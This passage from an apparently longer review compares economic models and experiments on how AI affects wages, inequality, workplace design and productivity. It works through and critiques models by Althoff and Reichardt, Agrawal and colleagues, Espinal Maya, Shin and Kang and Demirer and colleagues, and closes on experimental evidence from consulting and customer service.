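The least qualified workers gain the most, and fully qualified workers gain nothing. Penalties multiply across skills, so a worker who is two steps short in all five skills would gain 93% if AI lowered every requirement by one step. A multiplier φ that is the same for everyone cannot produce this pattern.

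The 0.044 comes from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 and includes aptitude tests taken when they were young. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to rate the skills that 19,530 tasks require. Averaged by occupation, these ratings correlate at 0.79 to 0.93 with the official ratings. Althoff and Reichardt then inferred each person's skills in every later year from their job history and a guess about how fast people learn. They regressed wages on occupation, skills and shortfalls to estimate the penalty and the return to each skill, and adjusted the guess until the model best fit observed wages and the occupations that older workers chose. Mathematical and social skills have the highest returns.

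The estimated model reproduces pay differences fairly well, with a ratio of 75th to 25th percentile pay of 1.84, compared with 2.04 in the data. It is much worse at predicting which jobs people move to. The correlation between predicted and actual moves is 0.56 for 22 broad occupational groups but only 0.20 for detailed occupations, so forecasts for particular jobs are less reliable than those for the whole economy.

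Language models also supplied the estimates of what AI can do. In the moderate of three scenarios, AI saves 25% of workers' time on average, can take over 22% of tasks, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one step. Average wages then rise by 28% in the long run. Augmentation adds about 22% and automation 8%, while simplification subtracts 3% because people doing easier tasks learn less on the job.

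Simplification has a much larger effect on inequality. The 90–10 ratio falls by 24% in the moderate scenario, by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if it progresses rapidly. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Easier tasks help weaker workers within each occupation and let them enter better-paid ones, where the extra competition holds down pay.

Employment and relative wages therefore often move in opposite directions, as they did for the two kinds of clerk. Architecture and engineering is among the occupational groups whose share of employment grows most and whose average wage falls most. Engineering is still among the college majors that gain value relative to others, which is possible because the occupation's average now includes the wages of many less skilled entrants.

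In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI simplifies writing, critical thinking and decision-making more than almost anything else. Verbal skill loses the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep more of theirs. This ranking is nearly the opposite of Espinal Maya's, in which judgement and complex communication gain most. The rankings differ because Espinal Maya's multiplier applies only to augmentable skill that a worker already has, whereas simplification makes up for a shortage of skill.

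Job advertisements provide some direct evidence that requirements are falling. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for simplification showed no unusual trend in their advertisements before 2022. By early 2026, the expertise of the language in those advertisements had fallen by an extra 0.4 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than a measured change in whom employers hire, because employers may also have changed how they write advertisements, perhaps by using AI.

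### What it costs to adopt AI

The 28% rise in wages assumes that every worker uses AI at no cost. In a second version of the model, adopting AI uses up part of a worker's output, to cover time, training and reorganisation. Althoff and Reichardt set this share so that the model best reproduces which workers were using generative AI at work in 2024. It ranges from 28% of output for the quarter of workers with the lowest learning ability to 22% for the quarter with the highest.

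A firm adopts AI for a worker only if the worker's output, after paying for any automated tasks, rises by enough to cover the cost of the AI. The rise has to exceed 39% for the slowest-learning quarter of workers and 28% for the fastest-learning quarter. If AI would raise output by 35%, the firm adopts it for the fastest learners, who end up 5% ahead after that cost, but not for the slowest.

With these costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15% in the moderate scenario, but the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. Inequality falls because the workers who gain most from simplification gain enough to cover even the highest cost. Halving or doubling the difference in costs between fast and slow learners gives similar results.

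The wage gain of 0.3% is probably too low for the long run. The estimate treats every reason for not using AI in 2024 as a permanent loss of productivity, although some people had not tried it and others worked for employers that banned it. The true gain may lie anywhere between the two versions' estimates, so the model is a much firmer guide to inequality than to average pay.

The model covers only wage inequality and has no unemployment. Althoff and Reichardt note that the owners of capital may gain more than workers do, so the gap between owners and workers could grow even if wages become more equal.

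### Tools and judgement

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate the skill of carrying out work from two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement means noticing that something could be improved. Payoff judgement means knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. Cognitive tools, such as design software or language models, make an improvement easier to carry out once somebody has noticed the need for it.

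The worker improves a piece of work repeatedly, and stops on failing to see anything more to improve. Each time, the worker chooses how much effort e to make. In a simplified version of the paper's main example, the net value of one improvement is

2√(s·e + T) − e

where s is the worker's skill in carrying out the work and T is the quality of the tool. The 2 stands for the value of a success, including the worker's payoff judgement. The best choice of effort is s − T/s, which makes each improvement worth s + T/s. A better tool therefore reduces effort and adds more value for people with low skill. The worker's pay is this value multiplied by a number that depends on how many opportunities the worker notices.

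Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality can follow a U shape. At first the tool makes up for weak skill, so pay gaps narrow. Later it increases the rewards of noticing more opportunities, so the gaps widen again. This would reconcile evidence that computers increased inequality with early evidence that AI narrows differences between workers doing the same job.

The table shows whether this holds for two workers, one with s = 1 and the other with s = 0.5. Each cell gives the more skilled worker's pay, then the less skilled worker's. "Better judgement" here means a 50% higher multiplier for opportunities.

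| Tool quality T | Equal judgement | Skilled worker has better judgement | Less skilled worker has better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 and 1.00 | 1.88 and 1.00 | 1.25 and 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 and 1.41 | 2.25 and 1.41 | 1.50 and 2.12 |
| 1 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 3.00 and 2.00 | 2.00 and 3.00 |

When workers have equal judgement, the gap falls to zero and stays there. Agrawal and colleagues state that a U shape appears here too, but their formula gives one only if effort can be negative. At T = 0.5, for example, the less skilled worker's effort is −0.5. If effort is held at zero or above, as in the table, inequality can rise again later only if workers differ in judgement.

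If the skilled worker also has better judgement, the pay gap falls from 1.00 to about 0.84 and then returns to 1.00. But the ratio of the two workers' pay falls throughout, from 3 to 1.5, so whether inequality rises depends on the measure. The ratio rises again only in the last column, where the better judge is less skilled at carrying out the work. In that case, better tools first close the pay gap and then open one in favour of the better judge. Someone with good ideas for apps who cannot program might be in this position.

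A better tool does not always make payoff judgement more valuable. A doctor who knows the right treatment for each disease benefits more from accurate diagnoses than one who does not. But if the tool leads the doctor to put in so much less effort that diagnoses become no more accurate, knowing the treatments is worth no more than before. In the example above, the drop in effort exactly offsets the improvement in the tool, as long as the worker still makes some effort.

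Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools make full automation less likely, because the designers of an automatic system have to specify its judgement in advance. Suppose a person notices the next opportunity for improvement 80% of the time and an automatic system 72% of the time, a missed opportunity ends the process, and future gains are discounted by 5% a round. The system's improvements are then worth 32% less in total, so it has to earn 46% more from each one to match the person.

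That usefully explains why a small flaw in judgement can cause large losses. The argument against automation is less convincing, because it assumes that the tool improves while the automatic system stays the same, when the same language model often powers both. As with the translator whose work AI eventually took over, the outcome depends on which of the two improves faster.

### Five kinds of technology

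In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories according to how they affect human expertise. These categories help to compare the models.

| Technology | Example | Value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | May rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
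| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Existing expertise loses value |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on oxygen sensor lets a technician do what once took a blood test and a laboratory | Rises for entrants, may fall for incumbents |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | New expertise gains value |

Althoff and Reichardt's simplification is a form of levelling, and so is an AI tool that lets workers do tasks they previously could not. In the last model, the tools for carrying out work level one skill and make another more valuable. AI that helps only trained users is labour-augmenting for them and does not directly benefit anyone else.

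In Autor and Thompson's model, automation can raise or lower pay, depending on the expertise needed for the tasks that remain. Software that took over calculation raised the value of accounting clerks' remaining expertise and lowered that of inventory clerks. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar distinction with Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors because they took over typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly because AI threatened the writing that studios pay for.

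They define a technology as "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They count only task-creating technology as unambiguously pro-worker. They add a third tool to the two aircraft-maintenance tools described earlier, one that trains mechanics to repair spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newly trained mechanics take no one's job. The tool that advises trained aircraft mechanics is a less clear case, because it also helps novices compete with experienced staff.

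Levelling can fail this test even when it helps far more people than it hurts. Ride-hailing apps made it unnecessary for drivers to know a city's streets. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60%, while their relative earnings fell. Existing drivers were worse off, but many more people gained a job they could not have done before.

The argument that AI can be pro-worker rests partly on reliability. A tool that replaces an expert has to be right almost every time, while one that advises an expert can be useful despite frequent mistakes. This argument is persuasive for aircraft repair but weaker where errors are easy to find and fix, as in much office work, and it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. There is also little evidence from tools in use. An assistant at the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time engineers spent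 on maintenance reports, but there are no data on what happened to their wages.

The case for new tasks has better historical support. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work raises pay only if it needs scarce expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and they paid little because almost anyone could learn them quickly. "Unambiguously" is also too strong, because in the task model's wage equations, new tasks for one group can slightly lower the pay of others.

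The Hamilton Project, which published the proposal, points out that pro-worker tools should also suit firms, since they let workers produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues blame the scarcity of these tools on the incentives of firms and developers, on past investment that makes further automation easier, and on an ideology in computer science that treats replacing people as the goal. Their remedies include public investment in AI for health care and education, changes to the tax code, stronger antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. The incentive problem is the most convincing of the three causes, because a firm that makes an expert's knowledge unnecessary saves on wages but does not bear the expert's loss.

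### Why the models disagree about inequality

Part of the disagreement is about who can use AI. In Althoff and Reichardt's model everyone can, and even with adoption costs, the slowest learners lose only six percentage points more of their output than the fastest. In the model of AI expertise, people without that expertise gain nothing directly from AI. Pay gaps therefore narrow in the first model and widen in the second, even though both treat AI as a tool that helps people do their work. As AI becomes easier to use, the assumption of wide access looks more realistic, at least for general-purpose chatbots.

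The effect on wages also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson find that pay changes a lot when an occupation loses tasks that are unusually hard or easy for it. Althoff and Reichardt allow for the same effect but find it small for AI, because the tasks AI can automate need about as much skill as the other tasks in the same jobs. Automation itself would reduce wage inequality between occupations if AI mainly automated the hardest parts of well-paid jobs, and increase it if AI mainly automated the easiest parts.

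The evidence for simplification comes partly from experiments in which less skilled workers gained most from AI. Lichtinger cautions in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such experiments mostly measure the effects of AI helping people, and are less informative about the effects of AI replacing them. A novice customer-service agent may catch up with an expert and soon afterwards lose the job to AI. Althoff and Reichardt's model includes automation, but it assumes no unemployment, so a worker whose tasks disappear always finds another occupation.

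The deepest disagreement is about judgement. In the model of cognitive tools, AI carries out work but does not make people better at noticing opportunities, so differences in that ability persist however good the tools become. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that AI simplifies judgement itself. If AI also suggested improvements, the multipliers of the two workers in the example would move closer together. Halving the difference from 50% to 25% would reduce the final pay ratio from 1.5 to 1.25, and an AI that noticed every opportunity for both workers would eliminate the gap.

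## A multiplier that depends on how work is organised

Differences in skill cannot explain why two firms with similar staff and the same AI get different results, as the two manufacturers did. Espinal Maya explains the gap by adding workplace design, W, to the multiplier on augmentable skill:

φ(D, W) = φ0(D) · g(W, H^A)

The first part, φ0(D), is the technology's potential and follows the same curve as the earlier φ(D). The second part, g, measures how much of that potential the workplace turns into output. W has five dimensions. The last column of the table gives the number of papers on each dimension in Espinal Maya's review of 120 papers. Some papers cover several dimensions.

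| Dimension | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | How clearly the AI shows its reasoning and errors, and how easily staff can override it | 17 |
| Decision authority | Whether the person doing the work can act on the AI's advice or has to wait for a supervisor | 14 |
| Task orchestration | How each workflow divides tasks between people and AI | 4 |
| Learning loops | Whether staff correct the AI, and learn from it, in an organised way | 22 |
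| Psychosocial environment | Stress, autonomy, surveillance and a sense of meaning | 87 |

Espinal Maya assumes g equals 1 for a neutral, "automation-centred" design, falls below 1 for a poor one and can rise above 1 up to some ceiling. Improving any dimension raises g, but each further improvement adds less. Some dimensions reinforce each other. For example, operators gain little from seeing the AI's reasoning if they have no power to act on it. Better design also raises g more when the workforce has more augmentable skill.

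Suppose the two manufacturers each have enough AI for φ0 = 1.63. If g is 0.7 at the firm that routes advice through supervisors and 1.2 at the firm that lets operators decide, their multipliers are 1.14 and 1.96. Nobody has measured g, so these values only illustrate the mechanism. The second firm produces 18% more in the corrected version of the earlier production function, with the same hardware and one unit of each cognitive skill. This is much less than the 71% gap between the multipliers because hardware and routine workers are the same in both firms.

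The formula has a fault when there is no AI. In that case φ0 is 1, so φ equals g, and the first firm's staff work at 70% of normal productivity because of how the firm would have organised AI it does not own. Applying g only to the gain from AI avoids this:

φ(D, W) = 1 + (φ0(D) − 1) · g(W, H^A)

| Formula | φ if g = 0.7 | φ if g = 1.2 | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ0 · g | 1.14 | 1.96 | 18% |
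| 1 + (φ0 − 1) · g | 1.44 | 1.76 | 6% |

Two-thirds of the output gap disappears. One advantage of the original formula is that it can represent badly organised AI making people less productive than they were without it, because φ drops below 1 when g is under 0.61. The revised formula can represent this only if g can be negative.

### When better design pays

A firm improves its design until the last improvement adds as much revenue as it costs. For dimension k, Espinal Maya's condition is

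p · F_S · φ0(D) · (∂g/∂W_k) · H^A · D = c_k′(W_k)

The left side is the price of output, p, times the marginal product of cognitive work, F_S, times the extra cognitive work that the improvement produces. The right side is the marginal cost of the improvement. The last D comes from the fault in the original production function, and the example below leaves it out.

Suppose each augmentable worker produces $50,000 a year at normal productivity, φ0 is 1.63, and a redesign costing $100,000 a year would raise g from 1 to 1.05. The redesign adds $4,075 a year per augmentable worker (50,000 × 1.63 × 0.05), so it covers its cost if the firm has at least 25 such workers.

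This threshold depends on the total amount of augmentable skill, but Espinal Maya expresses it as a share of the workforce's cognitive skill, H^A/(H^A + H^C), above which the most profitable design is better than the neutral one in every dimension. If the redesign has a fixed cost of $100,000, the threshold is 25% of cognitive workers in a firm that has 100 of them and 2.5% in a firm that has 1,000. The threshold is the same share in every firm only if the cost grows with headcount. For example, if the redesign costs $1,000 for each cognitive worker, it pays whenever more than about 25% of them are augmentable, whatever the firm's size.

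The proof also assumes that the benefit of better design grows without limit as H^A grows. This is not true when hardware is fixed and complements cognitive work, so the result requires hardware to expand along with skill. In the example economy, with φ0 still 1.63 and H^A equal to 1, raising g by 0.1 adds about 0.08 units of output. The gain rises to 0.095 when H^A is 2 but falls to 0.057 when H^A is 10, because the firm then has far more cognitive work than its hardware can use.

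The practical conclusion still holds after these corrections. Better design is not worth its cost in every firm, and Espinal Maya explicitly rejects human-centric design as a universal prescription.

### What the design model assumes

Espinal Maya defines a workplace as human-centric if improving any of the five dimensions would raise φ. But the model assumes that improvements always raise φ, so every workplace qualifies, including the one where operators only receive instructions. The result about profits uses a different criterion, that the design is better than the neutral one in every dimension. This would be a more useful definition because it distinguishes between firms.

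The assumption is also doubtful for decision authority. If an AI makes better decisions alone than with a person's help, as it can in the Bayesian model described earlier, giving staff more power to override it may lower output. A model could allow for this by letting g peak at a level of authority that depends on how good the AI and the worker are.

The claim that skilled workforces benefit more from good design is likewise an assumption about g. It might be true of a tool that explains its reasoning to engineers, but a clear interface could help the least skilled most by making up for what they don't know. Espinal Maya cites a customer-support experiment to support the assumption, even though novices gained most in it. Even if g did not depend on skill, firms with more augmentable skill would still benefit more from good design, because there would be more work for g to multiply.

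Espinal Maya calls decision authority the "binding constraint" on human-centric work and advises firms to start there, partly because only 14 of the 120 papers cover it. But the number of papers on a dimension reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how much it limits firms. If fewer papers meant a tighter constraint, task orchestration would be tighter than decision authority, since only four papers cover it. The dimension that most limits a firm is the one where an extra dollar would raise output most, and finding it requires estimates of each improvement's cost and its effect on g.

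The theoretical argument for decision authority is weak too. It relies on a model by Athey, Bryan and Gans in which an employer may keep decisions with a worker even though an AI is more accurate, because handing them to the AI would discourage the worker's effort. Employers in that model give people more authority than accuracy alone would justify, so it does not explain why they would give people too little.

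Espinal Maya proposes measuring design with a 36-item questionnaire, which nobody has yet tested on firms. One of its five dimensions is wellbeing, which covers stress and satisfaction and is partly a result of the other four. A firm whose AI works well for reasons other than design might get a higher design score because its staff are happier. Scoring interfaces, authority, task division and feedback separately from wellbeing would reduce this problem.

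### A multiplier that depends on judgement

Shin and Kang look for the missing variable in the worker rather than the workplace. They write effective human capital as

Ĥ = H · [1 + φ(A, C)]

Here A is how intensively a person uses AI, and φ is the proportional gain from AI, so φ = 0.5 means effective human capital is 50% higher. C is "convergence capacity", the combined ability to check AI's output against practical experience, know when to trust it, relate it to past events and likely consequences, and connect ideas from different fields. A surgeon can have extensive medical knowledge (high H) but low C if they cannot tell when a diagnostic tool is likely to be wrong.

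In this theory, AI adds nothing for a person with no C. For everyone else, more AI increases the gain up to a point, A\*, and then reduces it as people start to approve its output without thinking. More C always increases the gain and raises A\*. So a firm could lower its productivity by buying more AI, which is impossible when φ only rises with D.

Shin and Kang suggest a formula with these properties:

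φ = C^β · A^γ · exp[−k(A − A\*)²]

The constants β, γ and k are positive, and k combines two constants in the original. The table uses β = γ = 1/2, k = 1 and A\* = C.

| | A = 0.5 | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| C = 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| C = 2 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 2.00 |

The last row contradicts the theory. For someone who uses little AI (A = 0.5), doubling C from 1 to 2 cuts the gain from 55% to 11%, because a higher C raises A\* and the formula penalises using too little AI as heavily as using too much. The gain also peaks above A\*, at about A = 1.2 when C = 1. Replacing the last factor with exp(−γA/A\*) corrects both faults. The peak is then at A\*, and doubling C in the same example raises the gain from 55% to 88%.

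A harder problem is measuring C independently of productivity. If C meant whatever makes AI productive, the theory could never be wrong. Shin and Kang avoid this in principle by defining C through mental abilities. They have written a 24-item questionnaire for workers and their colleagues but have not yet validated it. Most items cover habits, such as checking an AI's answer more carefully when it seems surprisingly good. But one covers whether colleagues have called a person's work surprisingly original, which is closer to an outcome. Shin and Kang also plan to refine the cut-offs for low, medium and high C by looking at where productivity rises, which would define the groups partly by productivity.

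Shin and Kang's country scores rely heavily on judgement. One component uses an international test of problem-solving. Japan scored 552 on the test and received the top mark of 3, while South Korea scored 561 but received 1 because they judged that its result reflected human capital rather than C. They also raised Israel's overall score from 2.33 to 3 because of its start-up culture. They say they fixed the scores before examining productivity data, but Korea's combination of good education and slow productivity growth is the puzzle their theory is meant to explain. The scores are a poor basis for the cross-country regressions that use them.

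Researchers could get a better measure by asking workers to judge which of an AI's answers are correct and scoring those judgements. They could then give a random half of the workers the AI for their own work. This would test Shin and Kang's prediction that a one-standard-deviation increase in C will raise the productivity gain by at least 20%.

The claim that AI is useless without C is too strong. A traveller who cannot judge a translation still benefits from one that is usually right. Shin and Kang argue that AI will always need human interpretation because it cannot restructure a problem, as a person can by turning 84 × 25 into 8,400 ÷ 4. Language models can use that shortcut too, so the example does not show a permanent human advantage. It seems more plausible that C raises the gain from AI in work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

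### Deriving the gain from a workflow

Both g and C are numbers that summarise how well people and AI work together. The task-chaining model of Demirer and colleagues instead derives the gain from the order of the work and the time people spend on it.

Demirer and colleagues call a step manual if a person does it by hand, augmented if a person checks the AI's work, and automated if the AI passes its result unchecked to another AI step. For example, a data scientist might define a business question, let the AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, then check the draft and present the findings. Defining the question and presenting the findings are manual, finding and analysing the data are automated, and drafting is augmented.

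For a chain with one check at the end, the expected human time is t/(q₁ · q₂ · …), where t is the time per attempt and q₁, q₂ and so on are the success rates of the steps.

Suppose an insurance job has three steps, each of which takes 10 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes 4 minutes per attempt. The AI succeeds 90% of the time at two of the steps, summarising the claim and looking up the policy, but only 10% of the time at negotiating with the customer. The table gives the fastest arrangement for two orders of the steps.

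| Order of steps | Fastest arrangement | Minutes | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise, look up, negotiate | AI does the first two with one check | 14.9 | 2.0 |
| Summarise, negotiate, look up | AI does the first and last with separate checks | 18.9 | 1.6 |

The worker, the AI and the three steps are the same, but the time saved is 36% larger when the steps that suit AI are adjacent. Demirer and colleagues take the order of steps as given. If a manager can change it, the difference in φ is the direct gain from reorganising the work, for example by having staff look up the policy before they call the customer.

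The advantage depends on how long it takes to check a chain. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI only drafted it or also found the data behind it. This is hard to believe when the checker can't judge the quality of the data from the report. In the insurance example, the better order loses its advantage if each attempt at the two-step chain takes more than 7.2 minutes to instruct and check. The model also assumes that people notice every failure. If they miss some, a long chain may save time but pass more errors on to the customer.

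Demirer and colleagues matched the Claude usage records described earlier to 872 US occupations and found that runs of adjacent AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in nearly all random reorderings. They also used human ratings of which tasks suit AI to build an index of how scattered those tasks are. The index counts each run of adjacent AI-suited tasks as a single task, then divides the resulting number of tasks by the original number. Among occupations with the same share of AI-suited tasks, those scoring 0.1 higher on the index had a 1.4 to 2.3 percentage point lower share of tasks done by AI. A narrower definition of AI-suited tasks gave no clear relationship.

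Among similar tasks in different occupations, people were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. All these results fit the theory, but they only describe where people use AI and do not show that the arrangement made anyone more productive.

### Handing work over and redrawing jobs

Organisation also includes who does which steps. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a job costs

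(skill required for all its tasks) × (time for all its tasks + time to hand over the result)

Combining two jobs removes a hand-over, but the firm then needs a worker who can do both and has to pay that worker for both skills all the time. In the short run, jobs and wages are fixed, so AI can only save time. In the long run, the firm can redraw jobs and hire people with different skills.

One of their examples has two steps. By hand, the first needs a skill level of 2 and takes 4 hours, and the second needs a skill level of 4 and takes 2 hours. Handing the work from one step to the next takes 5 hours. With AI, each step needs a skill level of 2 and takes 2 hours. If each unit of skill costs 1 per hour, the costs are as follows.

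| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, two jobs | 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 | 26 |
| AI, same jobs and wages | 2 × (2 + 5) + 4 × 2 | 22 |
| AI, two jobs, less skilled second worker | 2 × (2 + 5) + 2 × 2 | 18 |
| AI, one combined job | (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 16 |

The same AI saves the firm 15% with the old jobs and 38% once the firm has combined them. A study that measured the saving soon after adoption, before the firm combined the jobs, would find less than half of the eventual saving. The gain goes to the firm rather than the workers, since much of the saving comes from no longer paying for the higher skill.

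Adding up skills may overstate the cost of a combined job. If supervising the AI takes the same skill in both steps, one worker needs a skill level of 2 rather than 4, and the cost falls to 8. But the model also leaves out the price of the AI, and including it would reduce every saving.

Better AI can make reorganisation suddenly worthwhile. In another of their examples, a firm has a short, highly skilled step that is hard for AI and a long, low-skilled step that is easy for it. If a is the AI's quality, from 0 to 1, its success rate is a⁶ on the hard step and a on the easy one. The firm can keep two jobs and use AI only for the easy step, which costs 10 + 2/a, or give both steps to AI and have one low-skilled worker check the result, which costs 2/a⁷.

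| AI quality, a | Two jobs, AI for the easy step | One job, AI for both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 256.0 |
| 0.7 | 12.9 | 24.3 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 4.2 |

Without AI, the work costs 18. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 saves the firm little, but slightly above 0.7 the single job becomes cheaper than the old jobs. At a = 0.9, a firm that still has its old jobs pays nearly three times as much as one that has reorganised. A smooth curve φ(D) fitted before the switch would not predict this difference.

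Demirer and colleagues also show how firms like these can add up to an economy-wide CES function. Each firm needs people who manage AI and people who work manually in fixed proportions, so it cannot substitute one for the other. But if firms differ in how well AI works for them, and those differences follow a particular distribution, the economy behaves as if the two kinds of labour were partial substitutes. An estimated elasticity may therefore partly reflect the differences between firms, and may change when those differences change. Demirer and colleagues choose the distribution that produces the CES result, however, and assume that all firms organise work identically. The aggregate function therefore leaves out the organisational differences that the rest of their model explains.

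### Organisational investment and the J-curve

Redesigning work takes staff time, training and management attention. Official statistics count the people who do this as inputs but usually don't count the new procedures and skills as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and rise later, when the firm uses what it has built. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021.

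For example, suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. Adding AI without changing anything else raises output to 103. If 10 workers instead spend two years redesigning the work, output falls to 90 in those years and then rises to 115.

| Year | Extra output, AI only | Total so far | Extra output, AI and redesign | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 3 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | +3 | 6 | −10 | −20 |
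| 3 | +3 | 9 | +15 | −5 |
| 4 | +3 | 12 | +15 | 10 |
| 5 | +3 | 15 | +15 | 25 |

The redesign's total gains exceed its early losses only from the fifth year. Researchers who followed the firm for just the first two years would conclude that the redesign had failed, while researchers who started in the third year would see a 15% gain and miss the earlier losses.

Demirer and colleagues' model explains only the second half of the J-curve, although they present it as an explanation of the J-curve itself. Firms in the model can reorganise at no cost, so better AI never makes them less productive. Their costs may stay flat for a while and then drop. An initial fall in productivity requires an adjustment cost, like the two years of redesign in the example.

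The US Census Bureau working paper found early losses and later gains among manufacturers, which fits a J-curve. But the results mostly concern industrial systems such as machine vision rather than chatbots, which need less equipment but may require just as much redesign of work.

Adoption costs nearly eliminate the average wage gain in Althoff and Reichardt's model because the model treats them as permanent. If most of the cost is instead a one-off investment, as the J-curve implies, the long-run gain is much closer to their estimate without adoption costs.

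Firms may also invest less in redesign than would be best for the economy. Espinal Maya gives three reasons: workers take what they have learned to other employers, competitors copy successful designs, and the public health system receives part of the benefit of less stressful work. If a redesign teaches each worker skills worth $10,000 and one worker in five leaves, the firm can expect to keep only $8,000 of that value per worker. The argument is weaker if workers accept lower pay while they learn, since they then share the cost. It supports public subsidies only for designs that raise productivity, and nobody yet knows which those are.

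The experiment with 515 startups is the best evidence that organisation matters. Firms were chosen at random to receive the case studies, so better management beforehand cannot explain why they did better than the others. The increase in completed tasks is a more cautious measure of the effect on productivity than the increase in revenue, which also depends on customers and prices. Both increases are effects of receiving the case studies, and the effect of reorganising may be larger, since some firms that read them probably changed little.

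The experiment fits task orchestration better than decision authority, because the firms mainly found more places to use AI. It does not show whether the first manufacturer would gain by letting its operators overrule the AI. Testing that would require a trial that gives every site the same tool and training and randomises only who may act on the AI's advice.

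## What experiments show about who gains from the same AI

If AI multiplied everyone's output by the same φ, all workers in a job would gain the same percentage. Experiments can test this by comparing the percentage gains of weaker and stronger workers. φ falls with skill if weaker workers gain a larger percentage, and rises with skill if stronger workers do. In the table, a weaker worker solves 10 problems a day without AI and a stronger one solves 20.

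| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| φ = 1.2 for both | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| φ falls with skill (1.4 and 1.1) | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| φ rises with skill (1.1 and 1.3) | 11 | 26 | 15 |

A uniform multiplier above one widens the absolute gap, here from 10 problems to 12. So if AI raises everyone's output but shrinks the gap, φ must fall with skill. This inference is useful when researchers report results in standard deviations (SD), which compare a change with the usual spread of scores, because percentages of such scores mean little. It assumes that each extra point represents the same amount of output. A growing gap is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when weaker workers gain more in percentage terms.

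Two problems can make φ seem to fall with skill when it does not. First, many experiments score work on a scale with a maximum, so someone who already earns 8 out of 10 cannot improve by 40%. Second, stronger workers may use AI less. If AI makes everyone 20% more productive while they are using it, a worker who uses it half the time gains 10% and one who uses it a fifth of the time gains 4%.

### Business problems, writing and consulting

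*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to diagnose a business's problem, and replied with a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The less educated participants had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, while the others had completed more than half.

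AI raised scores by 1.24 SD among the less educated and by 0.83 SD among the more educated. This narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD, so φ was lower for the more educated on this task. The limit on the maximum score does not seem to explain their smaller gain, because scores still varied widely among people with AI.

The chat logs show that both groups got a lot of help from the assistant. The more educated participants used it somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed prompts, which helps explain why a gap remained. The main limitation is that the task took about 20 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular firm or trade. In most jobs, stronger workers have an advantage partly because they know things not in the documents.

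Earlier experiments on similar work also found larger gains for weaker workers. In 2023, Noy and Zhang had 444 college-educated professionals do short writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. According to Cruces and colleagues, ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83, and weaker writers gained more. In the same year, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited AI, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. Performance improved by about 43% among consultants whose initial performance was in the bottom half and by about 17% among those in the top half.

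However, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of studies up to March 2026. The same people using the same AI can therefore have a φ above one on one task and below one on another.

All three experiments changed only access to AI, not how a workplace was organised. AI companies have since replaced the models that the experiments used, and several other papers published in 2026 report trials from 2024. The size of the gains may therefore be out of date, even where the pattern still holds.

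### Customer service

The best-known workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked customer-support agents by their earlier speed, resolution rates and customer satisfaction. With AI, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved issues at about the same pace, with no significant change, and had slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Among agents of similar skill, those in their first month gained most and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and AI did as well as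 agents with more than six months' experience and no AI.

Managers decided which agents got the assistant first, and agents received training at the same time. Because assignment was not random, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes among agents who had the assistant with changes among those who did not. They got similar results from an earlier pilot in which the company randomised about 50 agents, but the pilot adds little evidence because they could not identify its control group and had to compare the treated agents with everyone else.

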